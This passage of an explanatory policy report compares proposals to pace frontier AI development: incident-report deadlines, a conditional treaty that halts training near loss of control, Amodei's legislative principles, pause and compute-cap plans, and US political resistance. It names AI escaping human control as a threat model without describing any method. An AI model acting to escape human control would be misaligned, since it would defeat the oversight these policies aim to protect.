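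A deadline also needs a starting point. Suppose monitoring flags an intrusion on day 3 and staff confirm it on day 20. A 72-hour limit runs out on day 6 if it starts with the alert, and on day 23 if it starts with the confirmation. Starting with the alert will produce some false reports, but an agency can check its records and discard a mistaken warning. Developers could send a short warning at once and a full account later.

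### A treaty with the threshold left open

Some proposals would commit governments to act. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) described a plan from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, under which the United States, China and other countries would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Work on current models and narrow ones, such as those for climate research, could continue. Otto argued that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would have an interest in checking one another's compliance.

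The proposal leaves it to the signatory countries' public AI safety institutes to decide the most important question, which is how close is too close. One reader objected that this was hardly a solution, since the institutes would have to work out the crucial details later. Otto replied that the aim was to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. The treaty specifies an action and who declares the threshold met, but not the threshold itself. It also doesn't specify what happens if the American institute thinks the threshold has been met and the Chinese one disagrees.

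Otto suggested a numerical threshold for exceptions. A developer could go on building a more general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, which he gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Testing alone could not show this. If a system runs for n years without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its annual failure rate is about 3/n, so the developer would need about 150,000 years of failure-free operation (3 ÷ 0.00002). In practice, the regulator would have to judge an argument about why the model was safe, so the decision would still involve discretion.

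### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Besides the waiting period and the capability thresholds described in the previous section, he wanted three requirements:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model.
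- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wanted it to follow a well-defined process when using this power, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order.

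The waiting period is the most automatic of the five, though a company could still use the new model for safety research during it. The capability thresholds would leave far more to judgment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposed having a qualified body, such as the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, set them, and that he suggested no values.

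Even the less ambitious principles could be hard to enforce. thezvi supports requiring risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He also reports that the companies that have promised to accept embedded evaluators are not giving them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Another doubt is about Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the principles but said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking models unless catastrophic harm was imminent.

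### Those who want a pause now

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that a rule that applies only once a model is dangerous will take effect too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such a rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Since companies will press to continue, he expects regulators to approve dangerous models on weak arguments, which would give the companies official backing.

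In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead would allow.

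Lifland's group also estimated how much each measure would delay dangerous abilities:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (median) |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
| One 6-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days* |

\* For the pretraining delay, the estimate is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

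These numbers come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They suggest that a rule covering every new model matters more than a longer delay to a single model. Researchers can keep working with the models they already have while a training run is postponed.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a rule that doesn't require testing whether models are dangerous. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an auditor would check the figures, and each company would cut the share that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap on that share from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they considered useful only as time to arrange something more lasting. Because the cap applies whether or not a model is dangerous,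 a poor test can't undermine it, but it will certainly hold back some harmless research. The auditor would also have to decide which research counts as making models more capable, and companies would have a reason to label such research as safety work.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

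Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would be weaker if China agreed to pause too. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

### The Trump administration's objections

Trump rejected calls to slow AI development within two days of Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On social media, he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. Gold (2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*) wrote that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted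 even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

His administration has opposed much lighter rules than a halt. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. A December 2025 executive order had already created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

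A single national standard would spare companies from conflicting state rules, which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December debate are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to freezing state laws for three years in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

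The worry about losing to a rival depends on how China makes progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates support Gan's assumption that a follower slows down when it has less to copy, but no real slowdown has tested that assumption.

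The administration issued the Fable 5 order even though it opposed limits in general. No statute sets out when it may suspend a model, so it remained free to do nothing or to act within hours, and developers could not tell beforehand which it would do.

The Congress that takes office in January could change this. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. But if Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On those numbers, supporters would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin doubts that strong rules could win that many votes at the present level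 of concern, but he sees signs of enough support for mandatory incident reports and kill switches. Incident reports would give the government earlier warning and a kill switch would let it act, but officials would still have to decide case by case when to use the switch.
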